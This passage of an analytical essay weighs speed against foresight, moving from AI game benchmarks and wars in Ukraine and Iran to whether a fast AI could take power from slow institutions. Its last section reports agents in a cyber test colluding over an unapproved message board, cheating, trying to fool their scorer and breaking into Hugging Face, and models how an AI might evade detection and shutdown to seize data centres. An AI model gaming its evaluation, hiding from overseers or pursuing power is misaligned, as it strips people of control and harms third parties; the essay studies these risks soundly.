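The two modes had different sets of opponents, so these figures are not strictly comparable. But two versions of Qwen3-30B ranked in opposite order in the two modes. The version that reasons at length won 50% of matches with turns, more than twice as many as the quicker version, but only 42% in real time, fewer than the quicker version. It made 95 moves per game, while the quicker version made 492. GLM-4.6 did well in both modes, winning 71% and 75%, and Li and colleagues credit the fast computers that ran it.

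*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. GPT-6.1-sol took 19 seconds per reply, while Jev, a model that picks from a list of options, took about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of the six types when the games were paused. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5. The fastest model, which took a quarter of a second, scored 7.4, and the best score, 16.6, came from a model that took 0.8 seconds.

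People are sometimes faster than machines. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Realtime-Bench* that people succeeded in 72% of the game tasks and the best AI system in 32%. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average and the AI systems every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds, partly because the systems received only one screenshot a second. On web tasks with complicated instructions, such as bidding in an auction, the best system succeeded 52% of the time and people 7%.

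Small models built for one task can be very fast. In *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters* (2026), a tiny model trained on the shooting game took 29 milliseconds to decide and scored ten kills. GPT-4o-mini took 620 milliseconds and survived nearly as long, but scored no kills. *ROAR* (2026), which used a different shooter, found that slow models often fired at places their targets had already left.

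### When speed makes a bad player worse

In *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025), Kang, Zhang and colleagues tested models of different sizes in the fighting game Street Fighter and in simulated share trading. They could also make a model faster by storing its numbers less precisely, which makes its answers somewhat worse.

| Task | Model size (parameters) | Time per decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
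| Street Fighter | 1.5 billion | 142 ms | Rating of −1.25 |
| Street Fighter | 3 billion | 195 ms | Rating of 5.99 |
| Street Fighter | 7 billion | 354 ms | Rating of 2.33 |
| Trading | 7 billion | 386 ms | Lost 7% in a day |
| Trading | 7 billion | 619 ms | Lost 3% in a day |
| Trading | 14 billion | 713 ms | Gained 27% in a day |
| Trading | 14 billion | 1,302 ms | Gained 17% in a day |

The medium-sized model did best in Street Fighter. The game accepts only about five actions a second, so deciding in less than 200 milliseconds gives a model no advantage. The smallest model's extra speed therefore did not make up for its worse decisions.

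In the trading simulation, whoever responded first got better prices, yet the slower, larger model made money and the smaller one lost it. Speeding up the models increased the larger one's profit and the smaller one's loss. Kang and colleagues explain that faster responses don't help if the decisions are poor, and can increase the rate of loss. The figures come from two shares on a single day, so their exact size means little, but they are evidence that speed doesn't always make up for poor judgement, even when the fastest competitor gets the best price.

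### How long an answer stays right

The better choice between a quick model and an accurate one depends on how often the right answer changes. Lin and Wang (2026), in *StreamDecisionBench*, measured how much of the time a model's latest decision was correct as new information arrived, for example about whether a call centre should stop recording while a customer reads out a card number. If a model's accuracy doesn't depend on timing, then roughly

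share of time correct = accuracy × (1 − delay / how long each right answer lasts)

as long as the delay is shorter than the time an answer lasts. Given unlimited time, Jev was right 62% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 99.9%. Jev took 0.23 seconds and Astra 2.35 seconds. The formula puts the break-even at about six seconds. If each right answer lasts four seconds, Jev is correct 59% of the time and Astra 41%. If it lasts 20 seconds, Jev is correct 62% of the time and Astra 88%.

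Jev made the correct decision 58.5% of the time and Astra 49.5%, averaged over a range of speeds. When new information arrived only every eight seconds, Astra was correct 87.5% of the time and Jev 62%. The average gives extra weight to the fastest settings. If each setting were weighted in proportion to the time between updates, Astra would have the higher average.

Environments that respond slowly also favour the model that reasons better. *Timely Machine* (2026) gave models a fixed time to play text games. When the games responded immediately, a model with 8 billion parameters beat one with 32 billion in one of the games because it could make more moves. When responses were slow, the larger model was consistently best, as Amdahl's law would predict.

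### A fast player with a slow planner

A competitor may not have to choose between acting quickly and planning ahead. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested a quick agent and one that planned at length in three simple games. The quick agent's score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder, and the planning agent's fell from 0.92 to 0.05 as the time for each move shrank. A third design ran both at once and let the quick part read the planner's unfinished reasoning. It scored 0.50 in the hardest games and 0.58 under the most time pressure.

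In *JEV-Star* (2026), Jev played StarCraft II alone at difficulty level 2 and ran out of time without winning. With GPT-6 setting its goals about once a minute, Jev won all four games at levels 5 to 7 and lost at level 8. Adding the slower model produced a large gain, though there were only one or two games at each level.

A slower decision-maker can also do its work in advance, much as Guderian's staff did before the Meuse crossing. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games, test corrections while the game was paused and write short instructions. After two rounds of this coaching, Jev's average rose from 13.5 to 24.2, although GPT-6.1-sol gave no help during play.

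When Lin and Wang let a slow model correct a fast one, the pair did worse than the fast model alone at a high enough speed, because late corrections replaced newer decisions. The problem disappeared when they ignored any correction based on older information than the current decision. An army faces the same risk if headquarters can overrule the officer on the spot.

A model can also learn when to stop reasoning. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to play Frogger and Snake. When trained with the clock stopped, the model lost at least 97% of its reward under heavy time pressure. It lost only 18% after training that gradually shortened the time for each move. It then did at least as well as a version that never reasoned, even at the highest speed tested.

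### From games to open conflict

The harm done by a late answer should carry over from games to war, because it depends only on how quickly the situation changes. The size of the machines' advantage is harder to apply to war, since the programs that beat people had practised in a way no army can. Each AlphaStar agent of January 2019 had experienced up to 200 years of play. Its quick reactions relied on what it had learned in practice about how opponents tend to respond. That knowledge is a form of foresight, so AlphaStar's victories are not examples of speed winning without foresight.

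The conditions in practice also have to match those in the contest. A few weeks before AlphaStar's final test, the game's publisher changed the set of maps. Instead of retraining the program, DeepMind had it play only on the four maps kept from the old set. An army can't limit its battles in this way to the terrain and enemy weapons it has trained for.

AlphaStar's opponents had little chance to learn how it played, either, because it used anonymous accounts. DeepMind stopped one round of tests after players worked out which account was AlphaStar's. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't directly measure how easily people could exploit the program in repeated play. Many of the language-model tests have no opponent. In Lin and Wang's, for instance, events unfold the same way whatever the model decides.

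The loser of a game also learns within minutes that something went wrong, whereas McChrystal's task force raided at full tempo for about a year before violence in Iraq began to fall. Defeat in a simulation also has no lasting consequences. Heron's program scored 213 kills against other programs and was destroyed 16 times. If every fight ended in one of these two ways, it survived 93% of them. A real pilot with the same record would have about a 48% chance of surviving ten fights.

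## AI-assisted command in Ukraine and Iran, 2022 to 2026

Soldiers in Ukraine have had years to study the machines they face, unlike AlphaStar's opponents, and both sides change their equipment within weeks. The war in Iran was more one-sided because American headquarters used AI to process targets faster than Iran could match.

### Drones and jammers in Ukraine

Jammers can block the radio links that most small drones need and the satellite signals that guide many shells and bombs. When the Russians jam one frequency, Ukrainian drone makers switch to another, and the Russians then widen their jamming. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that a new weapon in Ukraine worked at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appeared. The hit rate of the American GPS-guided Excalibur shell fell from about 70% at first to 6% six weeks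 later.

If the Russians need six weeks to jam each new radio, a drone maker that replaces a jammed radio in one week has working drones 86% of the time, while one that takes six months has them 19% of the time. The faster maker doesn't have to guess which frequency the Russians will jam next, so in this case speed replaces foresight.

Some changes in drone design stay effective for longer. In 2024 Russian units began to fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable. The cable carries the pilot's commands, so jamming can't block them. Ukraine copied the design, though the cable adds weight, limits range and can snag on trees. Other drones carry software that locks onto a target and steers the last stretch without the pilot, so jamming near the target comes too late to stop them.

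Ukrainian drone units often send video and complaints directly to manufacturers, who therefore learn quickly how their drones perform at the front. Many units also modify drones in their own workshops. The government gives units points for hits confirmed on video, which they can spend on equipment in an online market, so manufacturers also learn from what units order. Drone cameras record most attempted strikes, which makes results easier to judge than they were for the American agency that fought roadside bombs, which often could not tell which of its projects worked.

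Watling and Reynolds (2025), in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, estimated that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. Yet drones caused roughly two-thirds of Russia's equipment losses. Like the insurgents' bombs, they are cheap enough that Ukraine can afford frequent failures.

This adaptation has not brought back the fast advances of 1940. Jones and McCabe (2026), in *Russia's Grinding War in Ukraine*, put the pace of Russia's main offensives since early 2024 at 15 to 70 metres a day, or at most about 26 km a year. One reason is that both sides adapt within weeks, so neither stays ahead for long. Another is that drones make surprise difficult. General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, compared the stalemate to the First World War in a 2023 essay and noted that each side could see everything the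 other was doing. A drone can find and attack vehicles in minutes, but an army needs hours or days to gather them for a breakthrough, and better software does little to shorten that time.

In August 2024, Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region and took several hundred square kilometres in about a week. They had kept the plan secret and chosen a thinly defended stretch of border. But Russia had time to bring up reserves, and by the following spring it had retaken nearly all of the ground.

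### What Maven does

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American headquarters used the Maven Smart System, software built by the data company Palantir, to find targets and organise strikes. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the steps.

1. Maven combines data such as drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one map. The version used in the Middle East drew on 179 sources in 2024.
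2. Image-recognition programs mark possible targets, and a person checks the labels.
3. The user picks a target, and Maven ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit it by time to strike, distance and fuel.
4. The user orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

Language models also answer questions and look for patterns across thousands of detections. When the war began, the model was Anthropic's Claude.

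Drew Cukor, the first director of the project that produced Maven, estimated that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. By Amdahl's law, collecting the data instantly would make their work about 33 times as fast. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

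Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), said AI had helped cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* also quotes an air force general who said threat warnings reached cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. That difference could save an aircraft under fire. Faster target selection matters less for bombers flying from the United States, since some of their round trips took more than 30 hours.

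### 13,000 targets in 38 days

General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the total above 13,000 by 6 April, the 38th day. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) and *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) cover the dates in between.

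| Period | Total at the end | New targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| To 12 March | About 6,000 | About 420 |
| To 28 March | More than 11,000 | About 310 |
| To 6 April | More than 13,000 | About 220 |

CENTCOM's figure of 13,000 covers what its own forces struck and excludes Israel's attacks, though accounts of the war sometimes leave this unclear. Caine credited the total to "United States joint forces" in remarks carried by LatestLY. Israel's separate total is about 4,000 targets and 10,800 attacks. The Jerusalem Post warns that the two countries' figures are not fully comparable, since one Israeli target might be a whole base. The 13,000 are targets rather than individual strikes, although Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* calls them airstrikes.

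More than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were what the military calls dynamic, meaning they appeared during the fighting and needed a quick response. Fast decisions matter most for these. The other two-thirds or so could presumably wait longer, and Caine said the opening salvos had hit hundreds of targets planned beforehand. The first day's tempo therefore depended partly on preparation, as the speed of Moltke's mobilisation did.

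### The war after the air campaign

The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and many of its commanders. Iran kept fighting under his son, firing thousands of missiles and drones at neighbouring countries and shutting the Strait of Hormuz, through which tankers leave the Persian Gulf. The intense bombing stopped in April, and in June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum meant to end the war.

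The memorandum did not end the fighting. In July American forces struck again after Iran hit a container ship, and Iran said it had closed the strait again, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran, Oman continue discussions on safe shipping through Hormuz*. That month Cooper told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was "mostly exhausted", according to an Axios report cited in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Faster targeting exhausts such a list sooner, but it can't add a target whose loss would make Iran give in.

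Iran's attacks on commercial shipping later increased. Kommersant's *Экспорт нефти из стран Персидского залива в ноябре* (2026) reports that 16 ships were attacked in August, 14 in September, 37 in October and 33 in November. In mid-November Iran also fired on American bases in Bahrain and Kuwait, after about two months without such attacks.

But O'Connor exaggerates in writing that only a few tankers brave the strait. Gulf oil exports in November were above 80% of their prewar level, according to Reuters' *Gulf Oil Exports Edge Down in November* (2026). Rising and Magdy (2026), in *Iran widens Gulf attacks, firing on a US air base in Kuwait*, credit American military escorts with much of the recovery. Other trade is worse off. Schuler (2026), in *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles*, reports that total traffic through the strait was still about 65% below normal and that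 refined fuel exports were at roughly half their old level.

The United States is blockading Iranian ports and had turned back or redirected at least 163 vessels by 4 December, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. That day Iran's top security official called the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable. On 5 December Iran said that explosions had hit five more tankers. *Iran War Day 282* (Nicastro, 2026) reports that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told a conference that the United States had achieved none of its aims, while CIA director John Ratcliffe predicted that Iran would have no oil income left by the end of the month. Nine months after a campaign that hit 1,000 targets in a day, the United States is relying on economic pressure, which works slowly.

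### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike destroyed much of a girls' elementary school next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children, while Breaking Defense puts the death toll at 175 or more. American officials have told reporters that the United States was involved, and press accounts blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its own findings.

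If the reports about old intelligence are right, the mistake resembles a raid in the two-site model that relies on an old sighting of the guard. Combining 179 sources in seconds doesn't make any of them more recent. It is unclear whether haste on the day played a part, because planners would have had time to check the site if they had put it on a list before the war.

The volume of targets still makes checking harder. Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 500 hours, or about 21 people working around the clock for a day. If the error rate stays at one target in 500, striking ten times as many targets produces ten times as many mistakes. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to make sure a target is legitimate.

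Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, thought the biggest risk was that nobody would examine the results of operations afterwards. He was less concerned with whether a person or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody checked, and AI that copies existing procedures can repeat such errors faster. McChrystal's task force in Iraq routinely examined the results of its operations, but to find its next targets rather than its own mistakes.

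### Mosaic defence

Iran had prepared for a fast opponent. In 2005 a Revolutionary Guard research centre formalised a doctrine called mosaic defence, which resembles mission command. It spreads command among many units so that they can keep fighting after an enemy kills their leaders. Araghchi said in March that Iran had spent two decades studying American defeats in the countries to its east and west.

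Caine said the first American strikes were "designed to daze and confuse" the Iranians, which is close to what Boyd recommended. A unit that already knows what to do without headquarters is much less vulnerable to such confusion, because it can still fire at a tanker even if nobody in Tehran understands how the battle is going.

*Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) argues that Iran's long preparation beat American and Israeli firepower. Iran planned to survive, attack the Gulf states and threaten Hormuz until the war did its enemies more harm than they would accept. This moved the contest to shipping and politics, where the number of targets struck mattered little. Decades earlier, the American military had identified Hormuz as the main risk of such a war. But two officials familiar with the planning said the administration had underestimated Iran's willingness to close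 the strait, and could probably have prevented the closure by placing naval forces there from the start. France had similarly failed to act on General Prételat's 1938 exercise in the Ardennes.

When Shuker and Milburn wrote in July, they could say that Iran was dictating the terms of peace. That is harder to say in December, with most of the oil moving again and the blockade hurting Iran's economy. A result can also fit Iran's plan without being caused by it. Still, they make a good case that Iran forecast the kind of war it would face better than the United States did. Mosaic defence also relies on a kind of speed, because local commanders can act without waiting for orders. Iran spent years preparing its units to do this.

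### The case for the campaign

Cooper says the United States met its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region, and there is evidence for this. Caine reported that the strikes had destroyed about 80% of Iran's air defences and hit 450 missile stores and 800 drone stores (Shafaq News, *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran*, 2026). CENTCOM counted more than 155 Iranian vessels damaged or destroyed. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) noted in November that fighting had not returned to its early intensity.

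These figures are the United States' assessment of its own success, and Caine's statement that Iran could no longer project power beyond its borders was premature, since Iran attacked the bases in Kuwait and Bahrain in November. But the United States seems to have achieved its aim of degrading Iran's military, which is a smaller aim than defeating the country. Others judged the war by what President Trump had promised. *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* (Turse, 2026) concluded in June that the war had met none of his stated goals.

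Maven is not to blame for most of this. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as designed. No one used the software to decide whether to start the war or where to put the navy. Shuker and Milburn also describe American and Israeli aims that only partly overlapped, and American aims that shifted over time, much as Hitler and Halder disagreed about the purpose of the campaign in 1941. Feldstein also faults leaders, who he thinks confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

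The failure may also have more to do with bombing than with AI. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, writes that strategic air power failed "yet again", even with AI's help. If bombing alone rarely makes a government give in, faster bombing is a poor test of what speed can do elsewhere. We also have no slower campaign against Iran to compare with this one. Without Maven, the Americans might have lost more aircraft and destroyed fewer missiles, and Iran might have done more damage. The war is not over either, and if Iran's oil income runs out and it accepts American terms, the early strikes may look like a useful first stage.

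### How much people should decide

Lacey predicts that forces with people in or on the loop will lose wars fought after 2030, in which he expects AI to run at least the decisive opening battles. As an early sign of the pace, he cites reports that Israeli commanders in Gaza sometimes had only 20 seconds to decide on a target that the Lavender system had picked. Yet he thinks officers will need to understand war more deeply than before. If people can't intervene once the fighting starts, they have to tell the machines beforehand what they want to achieve.

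The war in Iran gives Lacey's prediction little support. American forces kept people in the loop and were still much faster than the Iranians. They had mostly run out of targets by July, so removing the human check would have gained them very little. But Lacey is describing a war in which both sides have far more capable AI. In such a war, the slower side might lose its aircraft and launchers before its officers finished reading the first report.

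By contrast, James Johnson, a scholar of strategy at the University of Aberdeen, argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) that AI can't reliably replace people in orientation, the part of Boyd's decision cycle where they work out what a situation means. He concludes that human judgement becomes more important as armed forces automate more. He also doubts that restricting AI to tactical use would confine its effects to that level, because quick tactical actions have strategic consequences.

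Johnson wrote before today's language models existed, so his claims about what AI can't understand need retesting. His point about tactical automation has held up better. The strike on Minab was one of about a thousand that day. In November, Iran's ambassador to the United Nations was still condemning the military use of AI at the Security Council.

The Pentagon has also disagreed with its suppliers over human control. According to CSIS, Anthropic refused to drop terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

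Lacey and Johnson disagree about whether people should approve actions during a battle, but both want people to think harder about the battle's purpose. In Iran, one of the most damaging misjudgements was leaving the Strait of Hormuz unguarded. The planners made it before the first strike, when they had plenty of time to think.

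## Whether a fast AI with poor forecasts could outmanoeuvre slow institutions

The planners of the war in Iran had years to think about the Strait of Hormuz. Governments might have much less time if an AI tried to gain power against their wishes. An AI that predicted their reactions well would be dangerous for that reason alone. It is less clear whether an AI that predicted them badly could still win by acting and learning faster.

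### The argument from speed

The case that it could win rests on four premises.

1. The AI completes its decision cycle far faster than any government.
2. It gets useful feedback within that cycle, so it can correct mistakes before anyone responds.
3. Its early gains accumulate and make later ones easier.
4. By the time institutions respond, they can't recover what they have lost.

Writers on AI risk have mostly defended parts of this argument. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* concentrates on the first and last premises. It argues that people need time to notice problems and choose a response, so nobody can steer events that move fast enough. It compares this to driving, where even perfect brakes may not prevent a crash because the car keeps moving until the driver reacts. This version of the argument doesn't require an AI that wants power. AI Impacts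 also quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who worried that if highly capable AI arrives soon after the first serious warnings, people will have little time to act on them.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also thinks institutions are slow, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compares them to Treebeard, a tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. Legislatures are roughly this slow, but for many threats the relevant comparison is the fastest body with the authority to act. A network administrator, for example, can disconnect a server in minutes without a new law.

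### From a small lead to a decisive one

The most detailed defence of the third premise is Kokotajlo's (2019) essay *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. It argues that a modest lead over competing AI projects could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to dominate everyone else completely. Kokotajlo claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as it was in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of between four months and three years would be equivalent to those 30 years.

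Kokotajlo argues that a project could pull ahead of its rivals without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, which critics say no project could do. Suppose the leading project makes 12 discoveries a month and nine rivals make 10 each. Everyone keeps their discoveries secret but can use whatever is already public. Each rival then falls two discoveries further behind the leader every month, even though the rivals make 90 in total. Leaks would narrow the gap, but he expects them to speed up much less than research does. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb.

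If the nine rivals pooled their secrets, they would soon overtake the leader. Kokotajlo thinks this would be difficult because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. That argument has weakened as AI systems do more of the research, because a rival that stole the leading model would also gain much of the leader's ability to do research.

Kokotajlo also seems to overstate the value of a short lead. He equates six months with 15 to 150 years of earlier progress, but six months at 10 to 100 times the earlier speed is 5 to 50 years. Only the upper part of that range reaches the 30 years he needs. The winners in his historical examples also already had their weapons. Germany in 1939 could have beaten the armies of 1910 with aircraft it had built, whereas an AI project with equally advanced designs would still have to build them. By Amdahl's law, the time spent building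 limits how much faster thinking would help.

He calls the essay an argument by analogy and puts the chance that one project could gain such an advantage at 30% or more. Even if he is right, the project would win because it had better technology, so the essay is weak evidence about an AI that has only speed.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Actions produce results faster on computer networks than almost anywhere else, so networks are the best place to test the second premise. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of the evaluation group METR and a contractor for Redwood Research examined the agents' records in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

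About 1,200 agents, each in its own sealed environment, helped one another through an unapproved message board. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, reports that they found a general way to cheat within four hours. They then wrongly expected an automatic scorer to fail them for cheating, and spent days looking for ways to fool it. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the scorer worked.

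The agents therefore learned quickly but forecast badly. They could find out almost at once whether a command had worked, but they had no such feedback about the scorer. Some deliberately ended their own runs to gather evidence about it. Their speed did not correct their main mistake, and it let them get into another company's network while acting on that mistake.

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
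| 8 July | An agent sets up the message board |
| 9 July | First attacker action that Hugging Face later recovered |
| 13 July | Last recovered action |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, and OpenAI contacts it |
| 19 July | OpenAI identifies an attack on one of its own systems and starts revoking credentials |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its own agents attacked Hugging Face |

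The last three dates come from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, or one every 22 seconds on average, and found that the intruders had been inside its systems for roughly two and a half days. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents 11 days after the first recovered action. By then Hugging Face had revoked the credentials that OpenAI was calling about.

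Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that the company closed the way in, removed the intruders and rebuilt the affected machines. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Most of the agents' gains did not last, which counts against the third and fourth premises. Copied data is an exception, because a company can't recall it the way it can cancel a stolen password.

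The incident is weak evidence about an AI that wants to stay hidden, since the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI was slow. Agents had been using unapproved message boards during training since May, but nearly all the investigators' data came from a single week, and their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from the investigation.

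### Attacks on well and badly defended networks

The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network with good defences and no planted weaknesses. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to remain secure for much longer.

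*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026) states that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error also gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching. The test supports the first two premises but provides no evidence on the fourth, because nobody was trying to take the network back.

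Attacks on real organisations have been much less sophisticated. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's finding that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and their tools were noisy enough for defenders to detect easily.

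The two findings are compatible because most attackers used cheap tools on careless organisations, while the institute tested one of the strongest models on a careful one. The NCSC's reassurance could become outdated as better models spread. Its evidence also excludes attacks that nobody noticed.

### Institutional clocks

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give large AI developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). California allows 15 days. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would start 18 months after it became law. Amodei has proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one.

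| Institutional clock | Length | Median break-ins, one after another, that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| New York incident report | 72 hours | 4 |
| California incident report | 15 days | 23 |
| Amodei's proposed wait | 60 to 90 days | 93 to 140 |
| Start of most measures in the SAFE AI Act | 18 months | About 850 |

Institutions are less helpless than these very large gaps suggest. A company can cut off an intruder long before the deadline for reporting the intrusion to the government. The 18 months matter more if existing law gives nobody the power to act.

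### Discovery and early mistakes

An AI that learns by trial and error risks being discovered with each attempt. If people notice 1% of its attempts, it has a 37% chance of staying hidden through 100 of them and less than a 1% chance through 500. A faster AI reaches 500 attempts sooner, so it is also likely to be discovered sooner.

But people may notice something without understanding it. On 16 July OpenAI knew that AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, but it took four days to learn that the agents were its own. An AI could also practise in simulations that nobody monitors. That would help it find weaknesses in software but teach it much less about how a government would react.

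A single early mistake could bring a response that the AI can't undo. No learner can guarantee low policy regret against an opponent that permanently punishes a wrong first move. After the July incident, OpenAI said it had deactivated the main model involved, which stopped every copy at once.

An AI with many copies might risk only a few at a time, as insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan did with bombers. This works as long as the AI loses only those copies when they fail. Once the authorities suspect that the copies are cooperating, they have a reason to shut them all down.

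An AI might also accept risks that a government would refuse. A commenter on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, suggests that an AI might take a gamble with even odds of global control and destruction. This would make an attempt to take control more likely but would not improve its chance of success.

### Defenders with AI and standing rules

Defenders can use AI too, as AI Impacts notes among the objections to its own argument. Hugging Face's AI tools flagged the July intrusion, and AI agents then analysed the attackers' actions in hours rather than the usual days.

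However, the commercial models that Hugging Face tried first refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, so the company had to use an open model on its own computers. Other organisations can prepare for that problem, but David Chismon of the NCSC still expects AI to help attackers more in the short term because autonomous defences aren't reliable enough yet. Defenders also need an AI they can trust. If most companies used the same model for security as the one seeking power, buying more of it would not help them.

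A slow institution can also respond quickly by deciding in advance. For example, a rule that any account behaving strangely loses its access can take effect without a meeting. Like the vaccine programme that Danzig described, the rule depends on a rough forecast of the type of threat, not on its details.

A fast AI could search for actions that no rule covers, or trigger the rules on purpose until people switched them off. Rules that allow only approved actions leave fewer gaps but get in the way of ordinary work. The NCSC's findings suggest that many organisations haven't even taken well-known precautions.

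### Power, chips and territory

An AI that controlled many computer accounts would still depend on power stations, chip factories and land that other people own and can defend. These assets change hands slowly, and owners who lose access to their accounts still have their physical property. In the same 2014 discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that war takes large investments in people and equipment. He thought governments were more likely to confiscate the assets of a dominant AI company than the company was to seize everyone else's.

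Kokotajlo replied to another commenter that an AI could work through people, perhaps by advising one side in a war between human factions and ending up in charge, much as a few hundred Spaniards conquered the Aztec and Inca empires with the help of local allies. This would give the AI existing armies and factories. But it would have to predict what its allies wanted and when they might turn on it, so an AI with poor forecasts would be badly suited to this approach.

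Christiano also thought an AI might do well in open conflict against a completely unprepared world, but he would have been surprised if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible. Judging by the NCSC's findings, many organisations are still unprepared, at least in computer security.

### One contest with and without second chances

Suppose an AI is trying to take control of servers in a country's data centres. It forecasts badly, so only one attempt in ten succeeds, but it loses nothing when an attempt fails. It makes one attempt a day and gains three servers a month on average. At the end of each month, the government finds and takes back half of the servers the AI holds. The AI's holdings settle at about six servers just before the government takes its half, because the AI then loses three and gains three more over the next month.

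If the AI makes ten attempts a day, its holdings settle at about 60. An AI that made one attempt a day and never failed would reach the same number. Speed can therefore fully replace foresight when every move is reversible and failure carries no penalty.

Neither AI keeps growing, however, unless its gains help it make more. If its holdings multiply by g between reviews and the government takes back a share s each time, they keep growing only if

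g(1 − s) > 1

The government can make up for slow reviews by taking back more at each one. Holdings that double every 20 days multiply by about 2.8 between monthly reviews. If the government takes back half at each review, the holdings still grow by 41% from one review to the next. If it takes back 70%, they shrink by 15%. Taking back half every ten days would also work, shrinking the holdings by 29% each time.

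Now suppose the same AI has one chance to lock the government out of every data centre for good, and that the government will destroy it if it fails. The plan works only if five independent judgements about how people will react are all right. If each is 70% likely to be right, the plan has a 17% chance of working. If each is 90% likely, the chance is 59%. Acting ten times as fast would not give the AI a second try. Speed would help only if it gave the AI time for extra thinking that improved those judgements, or let it finish before anyone reacted.

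The government is in most danger when failed attempts do the AI little harm and a successful one has lasting effects. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of locking the government out for good and a 1% chance of alerting it. If the government could stop the AI the moment it was alerted, the AI would win half the time, however fast it acted. But any delay lets the AI keep trying, and a faster AI can make more attempts in that time.

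| Time from alert to shutdown | AI's chance of winning at 1 attempt a day | At 100 attempts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 52% |
| 1 day | 50% | 82% |
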